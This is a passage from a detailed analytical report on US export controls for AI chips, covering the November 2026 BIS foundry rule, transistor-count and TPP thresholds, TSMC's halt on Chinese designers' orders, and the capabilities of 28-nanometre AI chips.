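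Density: 54.2 billion ÷ 826 mm² ≈ 65.6 million transistors per mm²

Largest area: 30 billion ÷ 65.6 million ≈ 457 mm²

Computing power: 4,992 × 30 ÷ 54.2 ≈ 2,763 TPP

If the foundry counted the transistors in the layout file, the chip could therefore be slightly more than half the size of an A100, with a little over a sixth of the computing power of an H200. Under the simpler method, the largest die would have been about 333 square millimetres, because TSMC's 7-nanometre process can fit roughly 90 million transistors into a square millimetre.

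The chip has just under 30 billion transistors, which puts it below the transistor limit, but it would still need a licence. Being below the limit only overcomes the presumption that a chip falls under 3A090.a, and that category's performance limits still apply. A data-centre chip with a TPP of 1,600 or more is covered if its performance density is at least 5.92, and this chip, like the A100, has a density of 6.04.

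Slowing the chip by about 2 per cent would move it from 3A090.a to 3A090.b, a lower category for data-centre chips of mid-range performance. These also need a licence for China, although an exception covers some shipments if the exporter notifies BIS first. To avoid both categories at this size, the chip would have to stay below 1,600 TPP, about a tenth of an H200's.

An older process could give a Chinese designer more computing power without a licence. Nvidia's V100, from 2017, is a 12-nanometre chip with 21.1 billion transistors on 815 square millimetres and a TPP of 2,000. Its computing power is spread over such a large area that its performance density is only 2.45, too low for either category. The table compares these chips with a hypothetical smaller version of the H200, which does much more arithmetic per transistor.

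| Chip | Transistors | Die area | TPP | TPP per mm² | Under 30 billion | Category as a data-centre chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (7 nm) | 54.2 billion | 826 mm² | 4,992 | 6.04 | No | 3A090.a |
| A100 design reduced to the limit | Just under 30 billion | 457 mm² | 2,763 | 6.04 | Yes | 3A090.a |
| Same chip, slowed down | Just under 30 billion | 457 mm² | Just under 1,600 | 3.5 | Yes | Neither |
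| V100 (12 nm) | 21.1 billion | 815 mm² | 2,000 | 2.45 | Yes | Neither |
| H200 design reduced to 4,800 TPP | 24.3 billion | 247 mm² | 4,800 | 19.4 | Yes | 3A090.a |

### Why the count is only a proxy

The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote in January 2025 that a chip under the transistor limit was "very unlikely" to be an advanced AI chip. This is true of most chips, which use many of their transistors to store data, run ordinary programs or communicate with other chips. It is less true of a chip designed to do as much AI computing as possible with a limited number of transistors.

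An A100 has about 92 TPP per billion transistors, and an H200 has about 198. Nvidia doubled the figure within one generation, mainly by redesigning the arithmetic units and running them faster. A designer who matched the H200 would reach 4,800 TPP with about 24 billion transistors, and could pass the transistor-count test with a chip that plainly belonged in 3A090.a. Only the performance limits would then restrict the chip, and the foundry would again rely largely on the customer for information about its speed.

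The transistor count also covers many chips unrelated to AI. Some server processors and network chips have far more than 30 billion transistors. Under the January 2025 rule, an unapproved designer of such a chip needed approval or authorization, however little AI computing the chip could do.

### What changed in November 2026

On 15 November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, which deals mainly with data centres and with exports to countries where diversion is likely. Its foundry provisions keep the presumption but give designers fewer ways to overcome it if they are in places where advanced AI chips require a licence.

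The Korean trade press article *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026) reports that a foundry can no longer use its own transistor count, or that of an approved packaging company, if the designer or its ultimate parent is located in a country in BIS's groups D:1, D:4 or D:5. These groups include China, Russia, Vietnam and Saudi Arabia. The same applies to designers in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. For all these designers, the only remaining route is a statement from an approved or authorized designer.

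Under the January 2025 rule, BIS does not consider applications for approval from any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. BIS reasoned that such companies might come under "significant pressure" to give foundries false information. The same rule bars them from becoming authorized designers. A Chinese company's design subsidiary in Singapore is also excluded, because its ultimate parent is in China.

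If a Chinese company designed the 457-square-millimetre chip, TSMC therefore has to treat it as a 3A090.a data-centre processor and needs a licence. Even if TSMC counted fewer than 30 billion transistors and confirmed from measurements that the slower version stays below 1,600 TPP, these findings would not overturn the presumption. The same would apply to a television chip a tenth of that size if a Chinese company designed it and the process were 16 nanometres or below.

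If Nvidia had designed the same chip, its data sheet would still be enough. A German start-up could also use its own data sheet if it was authorized, and could otherwise still rely on a transistor count. A Singaporean start-up with no Chinese parent can no longer rely on the count, and Singapore is not in the country groups whose companies can be authorized. The start-up would have to ask BIS to approve it by name, and until BIS did, TSMC would need a licence to send the chip to Singapore.

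*TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* (Morales, 2026) describes the November rule as barring factories from relying on customers' specifications to judge what a design can do. That was already true for Chinese customers from January 2025, when the presumption also began to cover the decade-old 16- and 14-nanometre nodes. The November rule removed the means of proving that a Chinese-designed chip was harmless. For these customers, the test now depends on who designed the chip, and its performance matters only if BIS considers it in a licence decision.

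### BIS's reasons

BIS justifies the change by saying it needs "critical oversight" of companies from certain countries that want to use advanced factories in third countries. 이 gives a more concrete explanation, that Chinese investors set up front companies in south-east Asia, keep each chip's transistor count below the limit, and have AI chips made in South Korea or Taiwan. This would explain why the rule treats designers in Singapore and Malaysia the same as those in China.

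Removing the transistor count is harder to justify as a way to stop customers from lying. The count came from the foundry or from a packaging company that the US government had vetted, so a Chinese designer could not pass just by lying about its chip's performance. The remaining route does rely on the designer's word, but only for designers that BIS trusts. A better argument for the change is that the count was too loose, because a modern design could exceed the performance limits with fewer than 30 billion transistors and the foundry might not find out. Even chips that stayed within every limit gave Chinese companies a lawful supply of AI processors. Washington may have decided to stop tolerating this, though BIS has not put it in those terms.

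BIS could have monitored advanced orders from Chinese companies without requiring a licence. It could have asked foundries to report every such order, just as authorized designers already report certain orders each quarter. A licence requirement also allows BIS to refuse an order.

The Bureau of Industry and Security said in its press release that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which is unusual for an agency to say about its own regulation. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal involving Jensen Huang, who at the time had left the post of Nvidia's chief executive and has since returned to it.

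### How BIS judges licence applications

A chip that a foundry must presume to be 3A090.a falls under that category's licence requirements, so the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would normally judge an application under its general policy for advanced chips. For years, that policy was a presumption of denial for China, meaning that BIS refused unless the applicant gave it a strong reason not to. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed this to case-by-case review for certain chips going to China and Macau. Nvidia obtained its H200 licences under the revised policy.

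Its conditions fit American products much better than Chinese ones. According to the text in the Federal Register, production for China must not take up foundry capacity that would otherwise serve users in the United States, and the buyer must screen its customers to prevent unauthorized remote access. Total shipments of the product to China and Macau also cannot exceed half of what the supplier ships to customers for use in the United States. Nvidia can meet this condition because it sells large numbers of its chips to American companies. A Chinese internet company that designs a processor for its own data centres has no American customers, so its limit would be zero.

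A licence application to make a Chinese designer's AI processor would therefore probably have to overcome the older presumption of denial. BIS promises case-by-case review in the November rule for licences connected with data centres that serve Chinese customers, but those licences fall under a separate requirement, so the review does not help a foundry seeking to make a Chinese-designed chip.

BIS's decisions are harder to predict for an ordinary phone or television chip that needs a licence only because nobody can overcome the presumption any more. The foundry could attach evidence of the chip's real performance to its application, and BIS would have little security reason to refuse a chip with a few hundred TPP and no connections for linking it to other chips. But even if BIS approved nearly all such applications, a designer could not be sure of its supply until BIS had decided. Consumer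 electronics companies plan products around fixed launch dates, so a delay of several months could be almost as damaging as a refusal.

### The timetable

The November rule is an interim final rule, so it came into force before the public could comment. BIS filed it for public inspection on 16 November, and it took effect three days later. Comments are open for 60 days, until 19 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster. BIS can then amend the rule but has no deadline for doing so. The January 2025 rule was still an interim one when BIS changed it almost two years later.

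Foundries had very little time to adjust. Morrison Foerster describes a 30-day clause, subject to conditions, for goods already in transit. Unfinished wafers were not in transit, and since a wafer takes about three months to make, many of the Chinese chips in production on 19 November could not have left within 30 days. In January 2025, by contrast, foundries had 15 days between the rule's effective date and its compliance date, and the November rule gave data centres 90 days.

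From 31 December 2026, unless BIS extends the date again, companies in Europe, Japan or Taiwan that have relied on authorized status must have applied for approval. Those that have not applied can still use a transistor count, but only for chips under the limit. Some designers of large chips could therefore need a licence for certain destinations, even though they have no connection with China.

### Industry's objections

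The fullest set of objections dates from the first version of the rule. In March 2025, the Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), which represents nearly the whole US chip industry by revenue, asked BIS to exempt chips with fewer than 10 billion transistors. It argued that these chips were far below the level that worried the government and unlikely to be useful for training AI models. It suggested that if BIS was concerned about small chips with high-bandwidth memory, it could limit the exemption to chips without such memory or fast connections to other dies.

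BIS can answer the broad version of this request with the H200 comparison. Ten billion transistors in a design as efficient as the H200 would provide about 1,980 TPP on a die of roughly 100 square millimetres, and the chip's high performance density would put it in 3A090.a. The narrower version is much more persuasive, because a chip of this size would be of little use in a data centre without fast memory or a way to combine it with other dies. The exemption would still cover many of the controllers in cars and televisions.

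This matters more after November 2026 than it did when the association wrote. Under the January 2025 rule, the designer of a small chip only had to complete some paperwork, because any approved packaging company could confirm the transistor count. A Chinese designer now needs a licence for the same chip. An exemption for small chips without fast memory would restore much of the ordinary trade, with very little loss of control over AI.

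The association also asked for an exemption for prototypes. Foundries commonly put designs from several customers on one wafer to share the cost, and each customer receives a few hundred dies for testing. The association proposed a ceiling of 600 bare dies or ten wafers per customer in each production run. If all 600 dies were the hypothetical 2,763-TPP chip, they would total about 1.7 million TPP, a seventh of the new limit for data centres that serve Chinese customers. This supports the association's claim that prototypes are too few to matter for AI training. But ten wafers would hold about twice as many dies, and a customer could book several runs, so BIS would also need an annual limit. Prototypes are also useful for more than their computing power, because a designer has to test a chip before ordering it in volume.

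The association wanted BIS to leave "dummy" transistors out of the count. These do no work, but designers fill empty parts of a layout with them to keep the surface even while the factory polishes and etches it. BIS had written that a foundry could estimate the number of "both active and passive" transistors from the layout file, and the obvious reading is that dummies count. A designer could therefore lose an order because dummies pushed the chip just over the limit.

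The association also pointed out that a foundry needed the packaging company's attestation before it shipped the wafers, when the packaging company had not yet seen the product. It wanted BIS to drop the requirement for shipments to approved packaging companies. The rule's design partly answers this objection, because the two companies can work out the number of transistors in each package in advance. The number on each die is fixed when the wafer is finished, and the packaging company knows from the order how many dies will go into each package. Problems would arise only if the customer changed the plan afterwards, and an approved company could refuse the change.

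BIS is not known to have replied publicly to the association. Under the November rule, Chinese designers cannot use a transistor count, so the disputes about dummy transistors and early attestations are irrelevant to them, but the disputes still matter to unapproved designers elsewhere.

The first complaints about the November rule came from companies that stood to lose orders. 이 reports concern about the effect on Samsung's foundry business and South Korea's packaging companies. Six of the 24 approved packaging and test companies are South Korean, and smaller designers without approved status were the main users of the transistor count. The damage to South Korea should be limited, because its designers can still use the count or become authorized. Its factories lose business from Chinese and south-east Asian designers and cannot win it back by checking chips more carefully, because no check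 they carry out will satisfy the rule.

The Semiconductor Industry Association worried more broadly that export controls push customers towards suppliers outside US control. This rule leaves customers few alternatives, because it binds every foundry outside mainland China that offers these processes. A Chinese designer that cannot get a licence can redesign its chip for an older process abroad or have it made in China. If Chinese factories had enough advanced capacity, the rule would mainly transfer orders to them from Taiwan and South Korea. While their capacity remains short, every phone or car chip they take on competes with AI processors for the same production lines, an effect Washington may welcome.

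## What TSMC told its Chinese customers in November 2026

TSMC has not published the instructions it gave after the November rule took effect. In its only on-the-record statement, an e-mail to Reuters on 20 November, TSMC said that it would comply with the new regulations "as applicable" and that it does not comment on market rumours. All more specific information comes from unnamed people who spoke to the Financial Times, Reuters and Nikkei Asia.

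The Financial Times was first to report the suspension, on 19 November. *美 수출통제 강화에 삼성·TSMC, 중국행 첨단 칩 일부 출하 중단* (박, 2026), a Korean summary, says the newspaper reported that TSMC and Samsung had told Chinese customers they would stop shipping some chips until the US government licensed them. The summary adds that the size of the stoppage is unconfirmed. Reuters gave a much more detailed account the next day, which The Straits Times carried. Reuters's two sources had read TSMC's guidance, so they were probably not just repeating what a customer had heard. *TSMC and Samsung Pause Chip Shipments to China* (Faisal, 2026) says Nikkei Asia reported that TSMC was also holding shipments to some developers outside China while it reviewed their compliance.

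The Financial Times and Nikkei Asia wrote about shipments, while Reuters' sources described a halt to orders. The difference matters because the US licence requirement applies to shipping or transferring a chip, not to making it. TSMC could in principle finish a Chinese customer's wafers and store them until BIS decided. But nobody else can use chips made to that customer's design, so if BIS refused the licence, three months of production would be wasted. Stopping the order is commercially safer, but a customer who gets a licence for an order TSMC never started will still have to wait about three months for the chips.

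TSMC also has a plant in Nanjing that makes 16- and 28-nanometre chips. Moving a 16-nanometre order there would not avoid the licence requirement, which also covers transfers within a country.

### Where TSMC goes beyond the rule

The halt at 16 nanometres and below follows closely from the rule. A Chinese designer can no longer use a transistor count to overcome the presumption that its chip is a 3A090.a data-centre processor, so TSMC cannot ship the chip without a licence. TSMC can still make the advanced processors that Qualcomm and MediaTek sell to Chinese phone makers, because both companies are approved designers.

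TSMC generally still offers affected customers its 28- and 40-nanometre processes. Both use planar transistors, so the presumption does not apply to them. Reuters' sources did not mention TSMC's 22-nanometre process, which is also planar. TSMC developed it from the 28-nanometre process, so the guidance may count the two as one generation.

The conditions on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and advanced packaging are harder to find in the law. A 28-nanometre chip needs a licence as an AI processor only if its performance puts it in a controlled category, and a single die of that generation is very unlikely to reach 4,800 TPP. Adding HBM does not change the TPP. The US has controlled HBM stacks since December 2024 under a separate category, 3A090.c, which does not cover a finished package whose main function is processing. A Chinese designer might therefore struggle to buy the memory, but TSMC would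 not normally need a licence to ship a slow 28-nanometre processor just because it had HBM attached.

Advanced packaging gives TSMC a better legal reason for concern. BIS judges a package as a whole, and a designer who joined several large 28-nanometre dies could bring their combined computing power much closer to the thresholds. A 28-nanometre die could also handle the connections in a processor whose computing dies came from a Chinese factory, and TSMC would then be supplying part of an advanced AI processor. If TSMC refuses any die that needs advanced packaging, it does not have to find out what else the customer plans to put in the package.

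TSMC therefore appears to have chosen both conditions itself as a precaution, at least for chips that stay below the performance limits. It probably loses little business from them, since few customers want to pair expensive memory with chips made on such an old process. It also has good reason to avoid borderline orders, because it may still face a $1 billion penalty over Sophgo. BIS may also have sent TSMC another unpublished letter, as it did in 2024, but none of the three news organisations is known to have reported one.

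Neither a low transistor count nor the absence of HBM automatically exempts a chip made at 16 nanometres or below from TSMC's review, according to InternetUA's *TSMC призупинила постачання чипів через нові обмеження США* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the Nikkei Asia article.

| TSMC's reported instruction | Does the November rule require it? |
|---|---|
| Halt affected orders at 16 nm and below until the customer has a licence | It requires a licence to ship; stopping production is TSMC's choice |
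| Refuse HBM at 28 and 40 nm | No, if the chip is below the performance limits |
| Refuse advanced packaging at 28 and 40 nm | No, if the whole package is below the limits |
| Hold some non-Chinese designers' shipments for review | In effect, because TSMC has to know where the designer and its ultimate parent are |
| Check major shareholders | Partly; BIS asks foundries to examine ownership under the data-centre controls |

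### The 7-nanometre access before 19 November

A source with direct knowledge told Reuters that some Chinese AI chip designers could still use TSMC's 7-nanometre process until the rule took effect. This seems to contradict BIS's November 2024 letter, which stopped TSMC from shipping AI chips made on that process to China. Reuters could not verify the arrangements, so the claim rests on one person, but it could be true in several ways.

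The designers most likely relied on the transistor count introduced in January 2025. TSMC told many Chinese designers that from 31 January it would ship chips at 16/14 nanometres and below only if a packaging company approved by BIS had packaged and certified them, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Halts 14/16nm Chip Shipments to Chinese IC Firms* (2025), which cites the Chinese trade site Jiwei. DIGITIMES's *Chinese IC firms may shift 14nm orders to SMIC* reports that TSMC suspended shipments for several designers who lacked the packaging company's signature. The condition applied to 7 nanometres as well as 16, so a small 7-nanometre AI processor could have qualified. This explanation also fits Reuters' statement that the November rule closed a route that had not required individual licences.

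This was lawful only if BIS had withdrawn or replaced its 2024 letter, which applied regardless of a chip's performance. BIS has not said publicly whether it did. General rules followed that letter, as they had followed BIS's 2022 letters, so BIS may have treated the 2024 letter as temporary.

The designers may also have been using the process for other products, since the 2024 halt spared phone chips and apparently vehicle chips. A company known for AI chips could therefore have kept ordering a 7-nanometre processor for cars. Reuters' source said only that the designers had access to the process, not that TSMC was making data-centre processors for them.

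BIS could have licensed some orders as well. TrendForce cites a Taiwanese report that the 2024 halt was really a review of each project, and that production would go ahead once TSMC had the necessary permits. Another outlet it cites expected the review to be strictest for chips that train AI models and thought chips that run finished models might pass. But a licence would normally have remained valid after 19 November, so licensing does not explain why the source gave that date as the end of the access.

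Some orders may have come through front companies. TSMC has suspended shipments to at least two developers using its 7-nanometre process because it suspected them of evading the controls on Huawei, according to TipRanks' *TSMC cuts off at least two chip clients over possible Huawei links*, which relays another Nikkei Asia report. But evasion is a weaker explanation for what Reuters' source described, because lying about its identity would not make a customer lose access on the day a rule takes effect, as relying on the transistor count would.

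If the designers used the count and stayed within the performance limits, their processors probably had at most about a tenth of an H200's computing power, so losing them only slightly reduces China's capacity to train large models.

### Checks on customers and their orders

TSMC's guidance also requires closer checks on where customers operate, their parent companies and major shareholders, who packages their chips and which route the chips take. The checks cover orders placed through subsidiaries or intermediaries abroad, including in Taiwan, the United States, Europe, Japan and south-east Asia. These details come from the same two people who described the instructions on process nodes.

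To apply the rule, TSMC needs to know where the designer is located and where its ultimate parent is headquartered. Checks in Europe and Japan are especially important, because a front company there could still use a transistor count if it hid its Chinese parent. Some design-service companies also turn a client's circuits into a finished layout and order the wafers in their own name, so TSMC has to identify the client behind the order.

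Shareholders matter because a company can have substantial Chinese ownership without an obvious Chinese parent. If three unrelated Chinese funds each own 30 per cent of a start-up in Taiwan, none controls it alone, but together they own 90 per cent. In the opening summary of the November rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security tells foundries to examine "direct or indirect ownership or control" by people in China and other arms-embargoed countries. But it says this in connection with the data-centre controls, and the summary sets no percentage at which a foundry should refuse an order. TSMC has to choose its own threshold, and a cautious one will delay some start-ups that merely have a Chinese investor.

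Another US rule gives TSMC a reason to check now who owns its customers. In September 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security extended its Entity List restrictions to businesses at least 50 per cent owned by companies on the list. It suspended this change in November 2025, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) prolonged the suspension, but only until 10 January 2027. A wafer that TSMC starts in late November will be finished around late February, so a customer half-owned by a company on the list could come under the restrictions while TSMC is still making its chips.

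The packaging company and the shipping route show where the chips go after they leave TSMC. A foundry that asks who will package the dies, and confirms the answer with that company, is more likely to notice than TSMC was with Sophgo if a customer plans to send the dies somewhere unexpected. An unusual route can also be a warning sign, for example when a company in Japan asks for delivery to a freight warehouse in Malaysia.

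TSMC can check some of its technical conditions without relying on the customer. A connection for HBM takes up a long strip at the edge of a die and needs thousands of closely spaced contacts, which an engineer can recognise in the layout. If a customer ordered a 28-nanometre chip and said it would use ordinary memory, TSMC could probably tell whether this was true.

Ownership is much easier to hide. A nominee can hold shares for someone else, and a company with no Chinese shareholders can agree privately to pass its chips on. TSMC can read company registers, ask for signed declarations and compare an order with the customer's known business, but it has no power to search offices or examine bank accounts. These checks may not detect a front company that is well funded, has real employees and sells a plausible product of its own.

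The rule and the checks would nonetheless have stopped Sophgo. It was openly a Chinese company, so TSMC would now need a licence because of its location alone, whatever Sophgo said about the chip and whoever its real customer was. Anyone trying the same scheme now would have to set up a convincing company in a country where designers can still overcome the presumption, and hide its Chinese connection through months of design and production. This is harder and more expensive, but it might still be worth trying for an order on the scale of Sophgo's $500 million.

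### Taiwan's own controls

Taiwan has its own export controls, which apply whether or not TSMC's factories use American technology. Its government requires permits for strategic high-tech goods, and in June 2025 it added Huawei and SMIC, China's largest foundry, to the list of organisations that Taiwanese companies need permission to supply with such goods. These controls are a useful second barrier when the customer is on the list, but they are less effective against an unlisted front company.

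Under a trade agreement with the United States, the economy ministry plans to go further and align Taiwan's regulations with the US foreign direct product rule, according to *Taiwan eyes US FDPR alignment to block AI transshipment* (Chuang, 2026). The change is meant to keep Taiwan from becoming a transshipment point for advanced chips and AI servers. The article appeared on 4 November, before BIS published its new rule, so the plan was not a response to that rule.

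Alignment would help most with the people and companies around TSMC, because TSMC already has to comply with US rules. A small trading company in Taipei that forwards chips to China may have no American suppliers to lose, and BIS cannot send inspectors to its warehouse without Taiwan's cooperation. If Taiwanese law prohibited the same shipment, Taiwan's customs officers could stop it and its prosecutors could charge the people responsible.

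How much alignment with US controls would add at the foundry depends partly on which rules Taiwan copies. The presumption about advanced chips is separate from the foreign direct product rule. If Taiwan copied the US list of controlled chips but not the presumption, a Chinese designer's 16-nanometre television chip would need an American licence but no equivalent Taiwanese one. Taiwanese controls also apply mainly to goods leaving Taiwan, so they would do little about a chip diverted after it reaches a buyer in Europe or Japan.

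### Events since 20 November

No licence or resumed shipment for an affected TSMC order had become public by 5 December. This is weak evidence about what BIS has decided, because BIS normally keeps individual licence decisions confidential. Faisal, citing the Financial Times, reports that the foundries told customers deliveries would stop while they applied for licences. Applications have therefore probably begun, but no figure is available for how many.

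Few applications are likely to have succeeded yet. US regulations generally give the government 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the president, and time spent waiting for more information may not count. An application that BIS registered on 19 November could therefore remain undecided until 17 February 2027 without being late.

Phone chips have the best chance of getting a US licence. According to 박, an industry source told the Financial Times that the US would probably license them but that the delays could seriously disrupt production. Data-centre processors designed in China have a much poorer chance. The more lenient review that the Bureau of Industry and Security introduced in January 2026 applies only to chips already on sale in the United States then, which excludes almost everything a Chinese company would now want to order from TSMC.

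No separate BIS guidance for foundries has come to light. The agency's press release on the rule dealt with remote access to data centres and did not mention chip factories. Foundries therefore still have to decide for themselves how large a Chinese shareholding should stop an order. InternetUA's summary says that further shipments will depend on TSMC's reviews, so some customers outside China could get their chips without a licence once TSMC has established who owns those companies.

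TSMC is not known to have said how much revenue it expects to lose. In 2024 it expected the halt on 7-nanometre AI chips to have little effect on its total sales, according to Harici's *TSMC to suspend production for some Chinese AI chip customers*. The new halt covers more processes and many ordinary chips, so the loss could be larger, but it cannot exceed TSMC's sales to Chinese customers. Those sales were about 11 per cent of the total in late 2024 and included chips made on older processes that remain available.

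TSMC breaks down sales by customers' country in its quarterly reports but not in its monthly figures, so the monthly figures will not show how much Chinese business it has lost. The report for the last quarter of 2026 is due in January, but the halt affected only the final six weeks of that quarter. The figures for the first three months of 2027 will give a much better idea of the loss.

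## What an AI chip can do at 28 nanometres without high-bandwidth memory

TSMC's 28-nanometre process entered volume production in 2011. A 28-nanometre chip has far fewer transistors than a 7-nanometre chip of the same size, uses more energy per operation and has a lower maximum clock speed (the number of steps a chip's circuits take per second).

TSMC's own engineers have published figures for the difference. Wu, Lin and colleagues (2013), in *A 16nm FinFET CMOS technology for mobile SoC and computing applications*, compared 16 nanometres with 28, and Chang, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *A 7nm CMOS platform technology featuring 4th generation FinFET transistors*, compared 7 with 16. Multiplying the two sets of figures gives the whole step:

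| Change of process | Logic density | Gain in speed | Or cut in power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 to 16 nm | 2 times | Over 35% | Over 55% |
| 16 to 7 nm | Over 3.3 times | 35–40% | Over 65% |
| 28 to 7 nm, multiplied | About 6.6 times | About 80–90% | About 84% |

A smaller process lets a designer make a chip faster or cut its power use, but not get the full benefit of both. At the same clock speed, a 7-nanometre chip does about 6.6 times as much work as a 28-nanometre chip of the same area, using roughly the same electricity.

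TSMC's other figures vary. One of its product pages lists a power saving of only 55 per cent for 7 nanometres over 16, but StatNano's *16FF+ (FinFET Plus)* (2016), a product database entry that repeats TSMC's wording, gives an improved 16-nanometre process a 70 per cent saving over 28. Depending on which figures one multiplies, an operation at 28 nanometres takes five to ten times as much energy as one at 7.

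Finished chips show a slightly smaller gap in density. Nvidia's GM200, a large 28-nanometre graphics chip from 2015, has 8 billion transistors on 601 square millimetres. The A100 is about five times as dense. An A100 made at 28 nanometres would therefore need between 4,000 and 5,500 square millimetres, but a lithography machine can expose only about 858 at once. The designer would have to split it into at least five dies, and joining them closely enough to work as one chip would require the advanced packaging that TSMC refuses to these customers. A single 28-nanometre die the size of the A100 would provide 750 to 1,000 TPP at the same clock speed, about a twentieth of an H200's.

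### Why the chip has to be redesigned

A chip designed for 7 nanometres has to be redesigned before TSMC can make it at 28. Grunewald and Phenicie explain in *How AI Chips Are Made* that an AI chip is designed for one process, using a design kit from the factory. The kit describes how that process's transistors behave and which shapes its machines can print. The designer can keep much of the code that describes the chip's logic, but has to turn it into a new layout, check that signals still arrive on time, and license new versions of bought-in blocks such as memory interfaces. Because the old design no longer fits on one die, the designer also has to decide which parts to leave out and adapt the software to the reduced design.

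Designing a chip for an older process is cheaper. Semiconductor Engineering's *10nm Versus 7nm* cites estimates by the research firm Gartner of $30 million and 100 engineer-years for a 28-nanometre chip, against $271 million and 500 engineer-years at 7 nanometres. The estimates predate volume production at 7 nanometres and are for general systems-on-chip, so they are only a rough guide to an AI processor today. On these figures, a team of 50 would need two years to design a 28-nanometre chip. Grunewald and Phenicie estimate that designing a cutting-edge AI chip takes a year or longer.

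Google designed, built and installed its first Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), a 28-nanometre AI chip, in 15 months. A Chinese company that began a redesign when TSMC suspended its orders in November 2026 and matched that pace would have chips in service around February 2028.

### Google's first TPU

The TPU is the best available evidence of what a 28-nanometre AI chip can do, because Google ran it in its data centres from 2015 and published measurements. Google built it only for inference, which means running finished models. Jouppi, Young and colleagues (2017), in *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit*, say its die is at most half the size of a 662-square-millimetre Intel processor, so no more than 331 square millimetres. It has a grid of 65,536 units that each multiply two 8-bit numbers and add the result to a running total, 700 million times a second:

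65,536 × 2 operations × 700 million ≈ 92 trillion operations per second

TPP = 92 × 8 = 736

For comparison, Nvidia's Rubin, presented in January 2026, is a 3-nanometre processor with 336 billion transistors. Nvidia lists 700 million trillion 8-bit operations per second for a data centre with 40,000 Rubins. That is 17,500 trillion per processor, which gives a TPP of 140,000. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia debuts Rubin chip with 336B transistors and 50 petaflops* (2026) reports the advertised 4-bit speed, which would make the TPP 200,000. But Lockwood, who keeps technical notes on supercomputers, assumes that this speed depends on skipping zeros. Nvidia's lower 4-bit figure for training also gives a TPP of 140,000, so 140,000 is the safer number.

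| | First TPU | Nvidia H200 | Nvidia Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit operations per second | 92 trillion | 1,979 trillion | 17,500 trillion |
| TPP | 736 | 15,832 | 140,000 |
| Memory attached | 8 GB | 141 GB | 288 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 34 GB/s | 4,800 GB/s | 22,000 GB/s |
| Power | 75 W | 700 W | About 2,500 W with its share of the data centre |

Matching one Rubin's computing power would take 190 TPUs, and matching its memory bandwidth would take about 650. The Rubin memory figures come from Hashrate Index's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Specs Breakdown*.

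The TPU delivers 9.8 TPP per watt and an H200 delivers 22.6, a much smaller gap than the difference in their manufacturing processes would suggest. This is mainly because the TPU does only integer arithmetic. Jouppi and colleagues cite an estimate that multiplying 8-bit integers takes a sixth of the energy and chip area needed to multiply the 16-bit floating-point numbers that developers generally use for training. The TPU also spends very little energy on fetching data, because its memory is so slow.

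A Chinese designer could improve on the TPU, because its grid takes up only a quarter of the die and the die is small. Enlarging the whole design to the area of an A100 would give about 1,840 TPP, or 12 per cent of an H200's. The enlarged chip's performance density would be about 2.2, too low for either category of controlled data-centre chips.

But extra arithmetic capacity would have done little for most of Google's own programs, because four of the six that Jouppi and colleagues measured spent much of their time waiting for memory. A network that plays the board game Go reached 86 trillion operations per second, close to the maximum, but an image-recognition network reached only 14.1 trillion and the slowest program 2.8 trillion. In simulations, raising the clock speed by 50 per cent hardly changed average performance. Replacing the memory with GDDR5, the ordinary graphics memory of the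 time, which was over five times as fast, raised performance 2.6-fold on a simple average of the programs and 3.9-fold when weighted by use. TSMC's conditions still allow this improvement, since GDDR5 is not HBM and does not need advanced packaging.

### The memory limit

The largest of those six models had 100 million parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. A language model today can have thousands of times as many, and the chip has to read them for each token (a word or part of a word) that it produces. A model with 70 billion parameters stored at 8 bits each takes up 70 gigabytes, so the shortest possible time per token is:

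At 500 GB/s: 70 ÷ 500 = 0.14 seconds, or about 7 tokens per second

At 8,000 GB/s: 70 ÷ 8,000 = 0.00875 seconds, or about 114 tokens per second

The faster figure is the bandwidth of Nvidia's B200, which uses HBM. The slower one is high for a 28-nanometre chip with ordinary memory. AMD's R9 390X, a 28-nanometre graphics card with GDDR5, reached 384 gigabytes per second in 2015. AMD's Fury X, another 28-nanometre card from that year, reached 512 with HBM. At the TPU's 34 gigabytes per second, each token would take two seconds, and just holding the model would require nine TPUs.

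This calculation assumes that the chip serves one request at a time, that the model uses all its parameters for every token, and that the chip reads nothing else from memory. The second assumption is false for many recent models. DeepSeek's V3, for example, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. Reading those would take 74 milliseconds at 500 gigabytes per second. The system still needs enough memory for all 671 billion because the next token may use different ones.

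The first assumption does not hold if operators use batching, in which the chip reads each parameter once and uses it to answer many requests together. One request needs two operations per parameter, so at 500 gigabytes per second it would use only about 1 trillion of the TPU's 92 trillion operations per second. A batch of 92 requests would keep the arithmetic units fully busy and produce about 650 tokens per second in total, though each user would still get only 7.

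Batching also takes up memory and adds delay. To continue a conversation, the model needs a stored record of what came before, called the key-value cache, and each user has a separate one. In Meta's Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, the cache for 10,000 tokens takes up about 1.6 gigabytes at 8 bits. For 92 users that makes 150 gigabytes, twice the size of the model, and reading it all for every token would triple the waiting time. Google had a milder form of the problem with one program, which its developers wanted to answer within 7 milliseconds. The TPU reached its maximum output with batches of 250 requests, but these took 10 milliseconds, so Google had to limit batches to 200 and accept 80 per cent of that output.

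A model has to process the user's prompt before it can answer. *DeepStack* (2026), a study of chips with stacked memory, calls this stage prefill and distinguishes it from decoding, in which the model produces tokens one after another. The chip can handle many tokens at once during prefill, so its speed depends less on memory and more on arithmetic. A 10,000-token prompt to the 70-billion-parameter model needs about 1,400 trillion operations. At full speed, an H200 would finish in 0.7 seconds and a TPU in 15 seconds. Faster memory alone would therefore not make a 28-nanometre chip good at processing long documents.

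### Linking many weaker chips

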